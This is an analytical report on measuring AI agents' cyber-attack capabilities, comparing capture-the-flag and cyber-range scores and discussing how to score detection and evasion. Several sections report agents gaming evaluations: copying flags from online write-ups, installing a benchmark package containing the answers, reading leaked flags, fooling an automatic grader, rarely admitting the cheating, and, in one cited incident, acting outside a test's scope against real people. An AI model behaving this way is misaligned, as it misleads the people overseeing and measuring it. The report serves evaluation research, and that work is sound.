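Subtracting points for each alert keeps more information than a pass or fail, but the result depends on how the monitoring software counts alerts. On the second CYBER RANGES network, it produced 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes of the attacker's scans. Even at 0.01 points per alert, the attacker would have lost about 42 points, more than the 32 steps on The Last Ones are worth. Counting all the alerts from one action as a single incident would give a more sensible total. The size of the penalty would still be a matter of judgement, so testers should also publish the number of steps and incidents separately.

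A separate evasion test, such as Irregular's, can't replace these measures. Multiplying a model's evasion score by its success rate on a range would be a mistake, because the runs where an agent sets off alerts may also be those where it is struggling.

Alerts are also easier to notice on a range than in a real company, where employees forget passwords, install odd programs and set off false alarms that may hide an attacker's alerts. AgentCyberRange included decoy machines to waste the agent's time. Decoys could also produce fewer false alarms, since no honest user has a reason to touch them.

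However a test measures detection, the tester has to tell the agent that being noticed matters. An agent with no reason to be quiet may choose the fastest method and set off many alarms. The tester may then greatly overestimate how easily a defender would catch the agent when it tries to hide.

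## Did the agent solve the task in the way the score assumes?

An agent can submit a correct flag without carrying out the attack the designers had in mind. It may have remembered the answer, looked it up, or come across it in a badly prepared test environment. A failure can also mislead, because the task may have been impossible or the model may have refused to try. To tell these cases apart, testers have to read the transcript, the full record of what the agent did and saw.

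### Flags obtained without an attack

A model that saw a solution in its training data can produce the flag without interacting with the target. Researchers call this contamination. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated attack tools, describes an extreme form called "soliloquizing", in which a model writes commands, makes up their output and prints a memorised flag in one reply.

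An agent with internet access can look up answers it hasn't memorized. For *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun gave the D-CIPHER scaffold a web search tool, and its success rate on the New York University challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it followed a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contains every flag.

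Agents can sometimes find a flag without solving the challenge. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that agents had taken a Cybench flag from a configuration file where someone had left it by accident. Guessing seems to be much less of a problem. Every model CAISI checked tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, usually by combining words from the challenge description, but none succeeded.

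A fault in the scoring can also let an agent pass. On CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a known vulnerability, and a program checks for a certain effect on the target server, such as whether it has stopped responding. GPT-4o was meant to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. It overloaded the server with data instead, and the program recorded a success.

### Failures that don't show inability

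Lee, Bae and Yun found faults in 26 of the New York University challenges, including missing files and incomplete materials. Failure on one of these challenges is weak evidence that the agent lacks skill.

A model that doesn't try causes a similar problem. In a 2026 audit of 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, *Every Model Cheats* found that Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 runs within six messages under one of the prompts, and in 13 it never used a tool. The audit excluded these runs instead of counting them as failures. Excluding them is right for measuring ability, but a tester who wants to know what the public version of a model will do should count a refusal as a result.

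A broken task can reward an agent for getting the flag without doing the intended work. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao et al., 2026) describes two examples. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed to examine, so it called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it needed to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. An agent that kept to the intended task would have failed both challenges, however skilled it was.

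### How CTF-ABACUS traces a flag to its source

Both examples come from an August 2026 study of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges, about one attempt per model per challenge. Three models came from American developers (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2). The challenges came from Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and Cybench. All the models used D-CIPHER, with model fees capped at $3 per attempt.

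Milner and colleagues analysed the transcripts with CTF-ABACUS, a system that works out where each flag came from. It first puts the actions of D-CIPHER's planner and executors into a single sequence and labels each one with a phase of an attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a flaw. It then finds where the flag first appeared and which step, if any, first exploited the target. The result determines the category:

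- In a genuine solve, the flag appears in the target's output after the agent has exploited the target.
- In an "undemonstrated exploit", the flag appears in the target's output although the agent hasn't exploited anything. For example, it may be readable in a file.
- A looked-up flag comes from an outside source.
- If the flag appears only in the model's reasoning, a person decides whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.

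Finding where a flag first appears is mechanical, but deciding which step counts as exploitation takes judgement, so Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged every run separately. The judges came from different developers so that neither developer's models would have an advantage.

Milner and colleagues report that the two judges' overall statistics were close, but not how often the judges gave a run the same label. For example, the link between the benchmark and how steadily an agent advanced through the phases was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 with Claude's labels, and 0.28 with GPT's. This is weaker evidence than agreement on individual runs, because two judges can find the same number of shortcuts in different runs. A check by security researchers is more convincing. They re-examined 92 cases without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7%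 of the verdicts of an undemonstrated exploit.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Claude labeled 72.9% of these as following an attack the agent had carried out, and another 10.9% as worked out in the model's reasoning, as a person might solve a cipher on paper. Of the remaining 171 flags (16.2%), 151 were exposed flags and only 17 came from memory or a lookup. If the human reviewers' disagreements are typical, the share of genuine solves would be about 70% instead of 72.9%.

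When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed an attack, the six models' scores fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (The paper says per cent, but the totals fit only percentage points.) Across all six models, excluding 47 unusable runs, 76% of runs recovered the flag and about 55% passed the stricter test. That test is too strict as a measure of ability because it also rejects flags that a model worked out by reasoning. Accepting those flags raises the score to about 64%.

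The models' ranking also changed, although the models lost similar amounts. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 means the same order. Models with similar scores probably changed places, so the reversals are weak evidence of which models cheat more. The size of the drop depended more on the benchmark than on the model, with scores falling by an average of 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF.

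Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31%, but a faulty set-up may partly explain that figure. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the smaller DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of Cybench with a limit of $0.80 per run, while the median model in Milner and colleagues' tests recovered only 36% of the flags. The scaffolds differed, but if other servers in Milner and colleagues' tests were also unreachable, agents would have had fewer chances to solve challenges properly, so shortcuts would have made up more of the successes.

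CTF-ABACUS can't detect every effect of contamination. If a model has memorized the published method and carries it out on the target, the transcript shows a real attack and CTF-ABACUS records a genuine solve. The 17 cases of memory or lookup therefore exclude any runs in which the model had memorized the method but not the flag.

### What AISI and CAISI found in their own tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks its explicit rules, and reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

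AISI used a language model to search the transcripts of its cyber tests for attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these as minimum figures because the search may have missed some attempts. The figures also include failed attempts, so subtracting them from a model's score would not correct it.

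AISI corrects its scores by hand, with staff reviewing the transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. AISI says that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in those results. The review is a good reason to trust the published scores more than raw ones, though reviewers may have missed some cheating.

Asking the models whether they cheated can't replace a review, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI also found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more. Cheating rates vary even more on CheatBench, which isn't specific to cybersecurity. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on that test.

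CAISI defines cheating more broadly. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman write that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester built it, in a way that makes the result invalid, even if the model breaks no stated rule. CAISI distinguishes "solution contamination", in which an agent gets information during the test that reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

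CAISI searched its old transcripts and found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and 4.8% of runs on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. *Every Model Cheats* found that 37.1% of Cybench passes involved cheating when the prompt contained no warning. The figures differ partly because CAISI divided by all runs and *Every Model Cheats* divided by passes only. As a share of all runs, the 37.1% becomes about 15%.

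That is still far above 0.3%, but the tests differed. The later study used newer models and gave them web search tools. It also counted a pass as cheating if the agent cheated at any point, even if the cheating didn't produce the flag. CAISI had tested mostly older models, and only o3 and GPT-5 had solved Cybench challenges with solutions from the internet.

### What to do with a suspect run

A tester who finds a suspect success can count it as a failure, count it as a success or discard the run. In June 2026, METR (2026) showed how much this choice can matter when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks:

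| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The tasks weren't attacks, but a time horizon for cyber tasks would have the same problem if a model cheated on the longest ones.

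Counting a suspect run as a failure assumes that the model would have failed without the shortcut. Discarding the run assumes that the model would have done as well as in its other runs, which is probably too generous if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard.

*Every Model Cheats* offers a rough check, because the researchers also ran the models with a prompt that told them to solve the challenges legitimately. The first three columns of figures below, calculated from the study's results, show the success rate without this warning under each treatment of the suspect passes. The last shows the share of challenges that models passed without cheating after the warning:

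| Model | Count as failures | Discard | Count as successes | Clean passes after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 13% | 43% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% | 83% | 87% | 52% |
| All models tested | 26% | 31% | 42% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its 19 passes without the warning, but passed 20 challenges without cheating when warned. It evidently didn't need the shortcuts, so counting its suspect passes as failures would have greatly underestimated its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse after the warning, perhaps partly by chance, since each model had only one run per challenge. The average result after the warning fell between the strictest and most generous scores. The check is imperfect because it didn't cover remembered solutions.

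Testers should publish two scores, one that counts suspect successes as successes and one that counts them as failures. If the scores differ widely, testers need to close the shortcuts and repeat the test.

### Leaked solutions and unintended routes

Public challenges are the most exposed to contamination and lookups because competitors post write-ups after a contest. Lee, Bae and Yun compared the old New York University challenges with previously unpublished challenges from five live contests. Agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. Contamination may explain some of the gap, but the new challenges may also have been harder.

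When two models were told not to use anything they remembered about the old challenges, the average score fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This is weak evidence of contamination, because the instruction not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" might also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge.

Leaked solutions are much less of a problem on private ranges. AISI and Irregular don't publish solutions to theirs, so a model can't memorise them or find them online. But a range's many machines, accounts and connections give an agent more routes that the designers didn't intend, such as the one through Zero Energy's misconfigured router. It is much easier to check for such routes in a challenge with one program and one flaw.

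### When an unintended route should count

An unintended route doesn't automatically invalidate a success, because a real attacker would use any route that worked. The first thing to check is whether the route could exist outside the test. Companies do leave passwords in shared files, so an agent that uses one has done what an attacker would do. But companies don't keep a benchmark's answers in configuration files or publish walkthroughs of how to break into their networks, so an agent that relies on either has shown nothing about its ability to attack a company.

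Whether a success should count also depends on what the tester wants to claim. GPT-4o took the CVE-Bench server offline by overloading it. That might be all some attackers want, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the vulnerability in the task. CAISI now tells agents that causing the required effect without using the vulnerability counts as a failure.

Rules against outside help need the same care. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents may now download the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but may not look up exploit code. The ban makes sense if the evaluation tests whether a model can write an exploit itself, but the score will then underestimate what the model could do to an unpatched server, since a real attacker would use published code.

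Unclear rules also make comparisons between models unfair. CAISI's *Background* points out that a loophole effectively penalises models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. On a range, testers can avoid much of this problem by recording separately whether an agent reached the goal and which route it took.

### Preventing and detecting shortcuts

Unseen tasks are the best protection against contamination. CTFusion's software enters several agents in a live contest as one team so they don't fill the public scoreboard. Each agent sees only its own progress, and the organisers receive only the first correct flag for each challenge. But every contest has different challenges, and solutions soon appear online, so a tester can't repeat the test on next year's models under the same conditions.

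Blocking internet access stops agents from looking up answers, but it also stops legitimate research. CAISI saw agents do such research when they consulted documentation and used a public database of factored numbers for cryptography. It now runs its coding tests fully offline, but in cyber tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites. Safety is another reason to isolate tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted outside a test's scope in July 2026 and targeted real people and organisations.

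Designers have to repair tasks to remove exposed flags, the main problem in Milner and colleagues' study, because blocking the internet does not affect them. ddkang reports in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that two major repairs to that benchmark lowered agents' success rates. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, which should also reduce false failures.

Adding a warning to the prompt takes almost no effort and can reduce cheating, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, models attempted to cheat on 33.0% of tasks without a warning, 18.6% with the standard warning and 8.5% with a stricter one that threatened automatic failure. Eight of the 22 models still cheated in at least one pass under the stricter warning. The remaining attempts shifted from searching the web towards looking for answers in the test environment.

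A strict warning may also discourage legitimate attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20 challenges with the standard warning but only 14 with the stricter one, which prohibited "reading flag files directly". Reading such a file on the target is often the last step of a legitimate attack, so the model may have avoided that step even when it was legitimate. Each challenge was run only once, though, so chance could also explain some of the drop.

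Transcript review catches much of the cheating that preventive measures miss. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that gives several language models the transcript, the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model flags suspicious messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed the successful ones. Supplying the intended solution made the models much more reliable reviewers, especially on capture-the-flag challenges, where they had often mistaken a normal solution for a shortcut.

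Keyword searches are a poor replacement for reading the transcript. Milner and colleagues tried one on the command that first revealed the flag, and it marked 28% of the supported flags and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious. The same command can be part of careful analysis in one run and reveal an exposed flag in another, so a reviewer needs to know what happened before it. But a keyword search can help a model that reads the full transcript. The model that judged the runs in *Every Model Cheats* tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a keyword search to find passages for it to re-examine.

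Ranges are harder to review than challenges, because a long run produces far more text than a person can read closely. A range without a planted path, such as Zero Energy, also has no intended solution for reviewers to compare with the run. Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders help, but would also reveal how to solve a private range. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest private. This is practical for a large set of challenges, but not when an institute has only a few ranges.

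## Which scores can be compared, within and across the two formats?

In spring 2026, AISI ran the same models on both formats, so its results show how challenge and range scores relate when the tester is the same. On expert-level challenges, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also the only models to have completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate network.

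The models rank in a similar order in both formats, but the gaps between them look very different. GPT-5.4 solved expert capture-the-flag challenges about three quarters as often as Mythos Preview, but it never completed the cyber range in ten runs. It averaged at most 16 steps on the range, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

### Small gaps between expert-level scores

The four challenge scores match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes in 105 runs, so AISI probably ran 21 challenges five times each. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview would then be three runs, and two tests of the same model could easily differ by that much. Its lead over GPT-5.4 would be 20 runs, which is much harder to explain by chance.

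AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73%, or 77 successes if the number of runs was the same. Digital Watch doesn't explain why the score fell to 68.6%. AISI may have run the model again, changed the set of challenges, or reclassified a few successes after finding that the agent had cheated. Any of these could account for a change of five runs, and in a repeat test, chance alone could.

The change affects only the order of the top two models. Mythos Preview is ahead of GPT-5.5 if its score is 73%, but behind if it is 68.6%. OpenAI's system card also gives a different figure for AISI's GPT-5.5 result, 66.7%, which is below both of Mythos Preview's scores. The two models were probably about equally good at these challenges and both better than GPT-5.4.

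### Why a small gap can grow over 32 steps

A simple model helps explain how close challenge scores can go with distant range scores. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, the agent gets one try at each, and it succeeds at every step with the same probability p, independently of the others. The run ends at the first failure. The probability of completing the attack is then p^32:

| Success per step | Runs that complete all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
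|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | 27 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18 |
| 93% | 10% | 12 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 93% to 96.3% would barely change its score on a set of separate challenges, but it triples the number of attacks the agent completes.

Real agents don't fit this model well, because they can usually retry a failed step. If an agent gets up to three independent tries at each step, and each try succeeds with probability q, the probability of completing the attack is:

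[1 − (1 − q)^3]^32

An agent with a q of 70% would complete 42% of its runs, and one with a q of 52% would complete 2%. Without retries, neither would have a realistic chance of completing a run. These figures are similar to AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4, but the resemblance is partly luck. The steps of The Last Ones aren't expert challenges, and nobody has measured how often either model succeeds at each step on a single try.

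Retries also help less than the formula implies. A model that lacks the skill for a step will fail every time, and some failures make the next try harder, for example by crashing a service. Each try uses part of the token budget.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If Mythos Preview had the same 96.3% chance of success at every step, its unsuccessful runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. They averaged almost 18, which suggests that it got through most of the early steps reliably and then met a few hard ones, though seven unsuccessful runs are too few to be sure.

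The model shows why a small gain in reliability can produce a large gain on a range, but it can't be used to convert a challenge score into a range score. To make that conversion, a tester would need to know how hard each step is, whether the agent can recover from a failure, and how well it remembers what it found earlier.

### Can CAIBench's two scores be compared?

CAIBench, the collection of security tests that Alias Robotics published in October 2025, seems to offer another direct comparison. The models are now old, but the results are still a useful example of what can go wrong. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues reported these scores on Cybench's challenges and on their own ranges:

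| Model | Cybench | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 60% |
| alias1 | 31% | 50% |

The conditions changed along with the format, so the scores are not enough to conclude that GPT-5 was poor at puzzles but good at attacking networks, or that ranges were no harder than challenges.

The paper labels the Cybench scores "pass_100@1" and the range scores "pass_200@1", but doesn't explain the subscripts where it reports the results. The subscripts are probably the maximum number of interactions in a run. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to the scaffold used in these tests, defines an interaction as one reasoning step by the model plus any tool calls that follow.

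The subscripts are unlikely to be numbers of runs. CAIBench's robotics score, also labelled pass_100@1, is 22% because the agent solved 6 of 27 challenges, and all the range scores are whole tenths. Averages over 100 or 200 runs would rarely equal such simple fractions. If the subscripts are limits on interactions, the limit was twice as high on the ranges as on Cybench. The range tests also used a red-team agent, while the Cybench tests used an agent with a single tool.

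The ten ranges are small, run in containers, and include 14 challenges. Since the scores are whole tenths, the researchers probably counted each range as a single pass or fail. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then be one range, while Sonnet's lead on Cybench is about six challenges. The reversal in the ranking therefore depends on very little evidence.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe the ranges as realistic networks of several hosts, but they don't list moving between machines among the techniques needed for any range. Most ranges involve finding a way into a system and then gaining more control of it. One involves analysing network traffic and reverse-engineering a program, which are standard capture-the-flag skills. Two of the ranges, hackableii and bob, are also among CAIBench's basic challenges. Comparing their results under both set-ups would have shown how much the extra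 interactions and the different agent helped.

The paper lists 38 challenges from Cybench but describes the results as covering 35, so it is unclear how many the 46% covers. Anyone comparing that score with another Cybench score has to find out which challenges are missing.

The researchers were also ranking their own company's product. They write that alias1 matches the best current models on the ranges, although it tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and finished one range behind GPT-5. They did publish its less flattering Cybench score, which was 15 points below Sonnet's. The conflict of interest matters most for choices that readers can't check, such as how much the company adjusted the scaffold to suit its own model.

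Comparing scores within one column is more reasonable than comparing them between columns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did better than GPT-5 on this version of Cybench with this simple agent. The scores don't show whether either model was better at ranges than at challenges.

### AI and human teams in Hack The Box contests

Contests can provide a common basis for comparing scores, since people and AI agents attempt the same challenges at the same time. Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and competitions, held one in March 2025. It later used the result to argue that AI agents were good at simple puzzles and weak at longer attacks.

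According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents*, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams did, but humans far outperformed the AI teams on the "final multi-step challenges". The article reports the launch of a Hack The Box product for testing AI agents on ranges, so the company had a commercial reason to stress this difference.

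Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), the organiser's own account of the results, describes a 48-hour jeopardy-style event with 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. None of it took place on a range, so the results provide little support for claims about how AI and humans compare on ranges. If AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, only one was left that humans could solve and AI teams could not. Hack The Box suggested that this challenge might have disguised its code in a complex way, or required players to record the program's state while it was running.

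All eight AI teams failed this challenge, but Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that only about 14% of the human teams solved it. If each AI team had also had a 14% chance, all eight would have failed about 30% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI agents were worse than people even at this one challenge, and it can't show that they were worse at long attacks in general.

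The sources also disagree about how many teams took part. Anthropic says Claude came 30th out of 161 teams, while CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* says the best AI team finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams. One count may include teams that registered but solved nothing. Finishing 30th would put Claude in the top 19% of 161 teams but the top 8% of about 400.

Claude's place also depended on when it started, because the ranking took speed into account. The researcher responsible for it launched it 32 minutes late. An on-time start would not have changed the number of challenges solved, but Anthropic calculates that it would have put Claude 22nd overall and first instead of fourth among the AI teams.

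Anthropic's other contests show that a capture-the-flag percentage means little without the list of challenges. In 2025, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges (78%) in PicoCTF, a competition for high school students, and none in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, which are among the hardest competitions. The scores of 78% and zero came within a month or so of each other. About 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude's zero there doesn't distinguish it from most human teams.

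Claude's rank against human teams at a contest organised by Airbnb depended on when it was measured. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

### Challenges or flags in NeuroGrid

Hack The Box held a larger contest, NeuroGrid, in November 2025. According to Hack The Box, 1,337 human teams and 156 teams of AI agents registered and had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the best human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32.

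*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), a paper about the CAI scaffold, says that CAI won the contest's prize with 41 of 45 flags. If CAI was the best AI team, as this suggests, its result can be scored as either 89% of the challenges or 91% of the flags. The number of challenges and the number of flags probably differ because some challenges have more than one flag. The gap between the two scores would be larger for an agent that tended to find the first flag in a challenge and miss the rest.

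The choice of teams affected the result more than the choice of unit. AI agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field, but at 1.69 times the human rate among the top 5% of teams. The larger figure includes everyone who entered, even people who may have tried one puzzle and left, so the smaller one is a better guide to how the agents compare with skilled competitors. A human team solved the most challenges, which is consistent with both figures.

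### How developers and AISI report their results

Developers sometimes count success differently even within a single publication, as OpenAI does across several tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The table compares some of these tests with AISI's tests and with Anthropic's Cybench test from its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. A dash means that OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of runs.

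| Test | Tasks | Runs per task | What the score counts | Other stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in a browser component | 5 | Progress across all five runs together | Agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and its repair |
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | – | Flag found by the intended route | Token cap, no time limit, no internet |
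| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | 262 programs | 4 | pass@1 and pass@4 | No source code |
| OpenAI, Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges | – | Flag found | Agent receives the source code |
| Anthropic, Cybench | 35 challenges | 10 | Average success rate | Leaves out challenges Anthropic couldn't run |
| AISI, expert challenges | Probably 21 | 5 | Average success rate | 50 million tokens |
| AISI, The Last Ones | One network, 32 steps | 10 | Average steps and completions | 100 million tokens, no active defenders |
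| AISI, Zero Energy | One network, one goal | 12 for each Astra model | Completions | No hints, internet or safeguards |

ExploitBench has the most generous scoring rule. It defines 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program. OpenAI combines the signs from all five runs, so a model that shows four in one run and a different four in another gets 8 out of 16. If any run takes full control, the model gets full credit for that flaw. GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% therefore means that, on each flaw, it either succeeded in at least one run or showed all 16 signs across its five runs, though some runs may have failed.

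*PACEbench* (2025), which tests attacks on vulnerable systems, similarly counts a challenge as solved if any of up to five attempts finds the flag. Its scores therefore can't be ranked against AISI's averages.

OpenAI's tests also differ in whether they give credit for unintended routes. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different known flaw that it recalled in the same software, and it got full credit. In ExploitGym, a second model checks whether the agent used the intended flaw, so the same shortcut would have counted as a failure. Both rules are defensible, but a model that often takes such shortcuts would look much stronger on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym. OpenAI says the ExploitBench results may be inflated because the model had learned about old flaws in training.

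The number of tasks can also make scores seem more precise than they are. SRE-Bench has 262 programs to reverse-engineer, but they are variants of only 19 originals, made by changing details such as the compiler settings. With four attempts each, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. That gap is far too large to dismiss, but if two models were a few points apart, 262 versions of 19 programs would be much weaker evidence of a difference than 262 unrelated programs.

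OpenAI leaves some test conditions out of the cyber section of the card. It names the scaffold only for the tests that its experts supervised, where the agent used Codex with web access and up to 64 helper agents. It also doesn't say whether the model's safeguards were on during the automated tests.

Comparing one system card with another is risky too, because developers keep changing their tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI slightly changed ExploitBench's scoring and the software that runs it, which it says raised scores a little. It replaced the grading method for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, because the public version made too many errors. It retired its own capture-the-flag challenges because models had become too good at them. The model's system card has no results in its cyber section for the 15 range scenarios that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5.

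For ranking two models, an older model's score from the newest card is therefore usually better than its score from the card published at its launch, because the scoring is more likely to be the same for both models. OpenAI warns that these comparison scores may come from later versions of the older models, so they may not reflect how those models performed at launch.

### What has to match before two scores can be ranked

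A fair ranking requires the same tasks, the same rule for marking a run, and the same way of combining runs. Agents should also have the same budget, scaffold, starting information and access, and on a range they must face the same defences. The state of the safeguards matters if they could interrupt a run, and each score should come with the exact model version.

Similar difficulty labels don't make two scores comparable. Irregular sorts the challenges in FrontierCyber, its test on real software and hardware, by how hard it expects them to be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, so the labels were almost no guide to what was hard for this model. A tester who compared its score on FrontierCyber's Hard challenges with another model's score on "hard" challenges elsewhere could easily rank the two models wrongly.

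Two versions of the same software can also be different targets. In one of OpenAI's supervised tests, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public one. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. A table of results would list both successes as "browser compromised".

The one exception to the rule that the tasks have to match is a higher score on a harder test, which is evidence that a model is stronger even if the other model never took that test. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, while the newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 on The Last Ones, which AISI considers an easier range. This supports placing GPT-6.2 Astra higher, but only if Zero Energy is harder for models, and the faulty router made it easier than AISI had planned.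 A lower score on a harder test doesn't support any ranking, because either a weaker model or the harder test could explain it.

Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol shows how these conditions apply. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. Irregular tested both models on ten scenarios with the same measure and without access to the public internet. It doesn't state the number of attempts, the token budget or the scaffold.

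One tester published both results as a direct comparison, so it probably used similar conditions, and these gaps matter less than they would if two organisations had produced the scores. It is reasonable to rank GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol, because it solved more scenarios and was more consistent on the ones it could solve. GPT-6 Astra solved nine scenarios at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each scenario has equal weight, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at those nine, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 45% of its attempts at its six.

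The size of GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than which model is ahead. According to OpenAI, Irregular estimated that GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol per success across all of Irregular's tests, if both models were priced the same per token. A tight token budget would therefore have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score more, and a larger budget might have narrowed the gap.

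GPT-5.5's earlier score on the same benchmark can't be directly compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.5 averaged 26% on 11 scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on ten. Assuming Irregular removed one scenario and left the others unchanged, GPT-5.5's average on the remaining ten could be anywhere from 19%, if it had always solved the removed scenario, to 29%, if it never had. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be clearly better than GPT-5.5 or slightly worse.

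GPT-6 Astra's scores are even harder to compare across formats. It averaged 59% on the long scenarios and 52% on Irregular's single challenges in evasion, but a different mix of scenarios or challenges could reverse the order of the two scores without any change in the model. The scores therefore don't show that long attacks are easier for the model than avoiding detection.

The ranking of the two models can be compared across formats. GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead on the long scenarios. On the single challenges, it leads in two areas and is practically level in evasion. Those two leads look small partly because GPT-6 Astra could score no higher than 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% in network attack, and an agent that succeeded at each step at that rate would complete ten such steps in a row only 54% of the time. The long scenarios also require planning and recovery from mistakes, which the single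 challenges barely test. Irregular's results can't show how much each of these factors contributes to the larger gap on the long scenarios.
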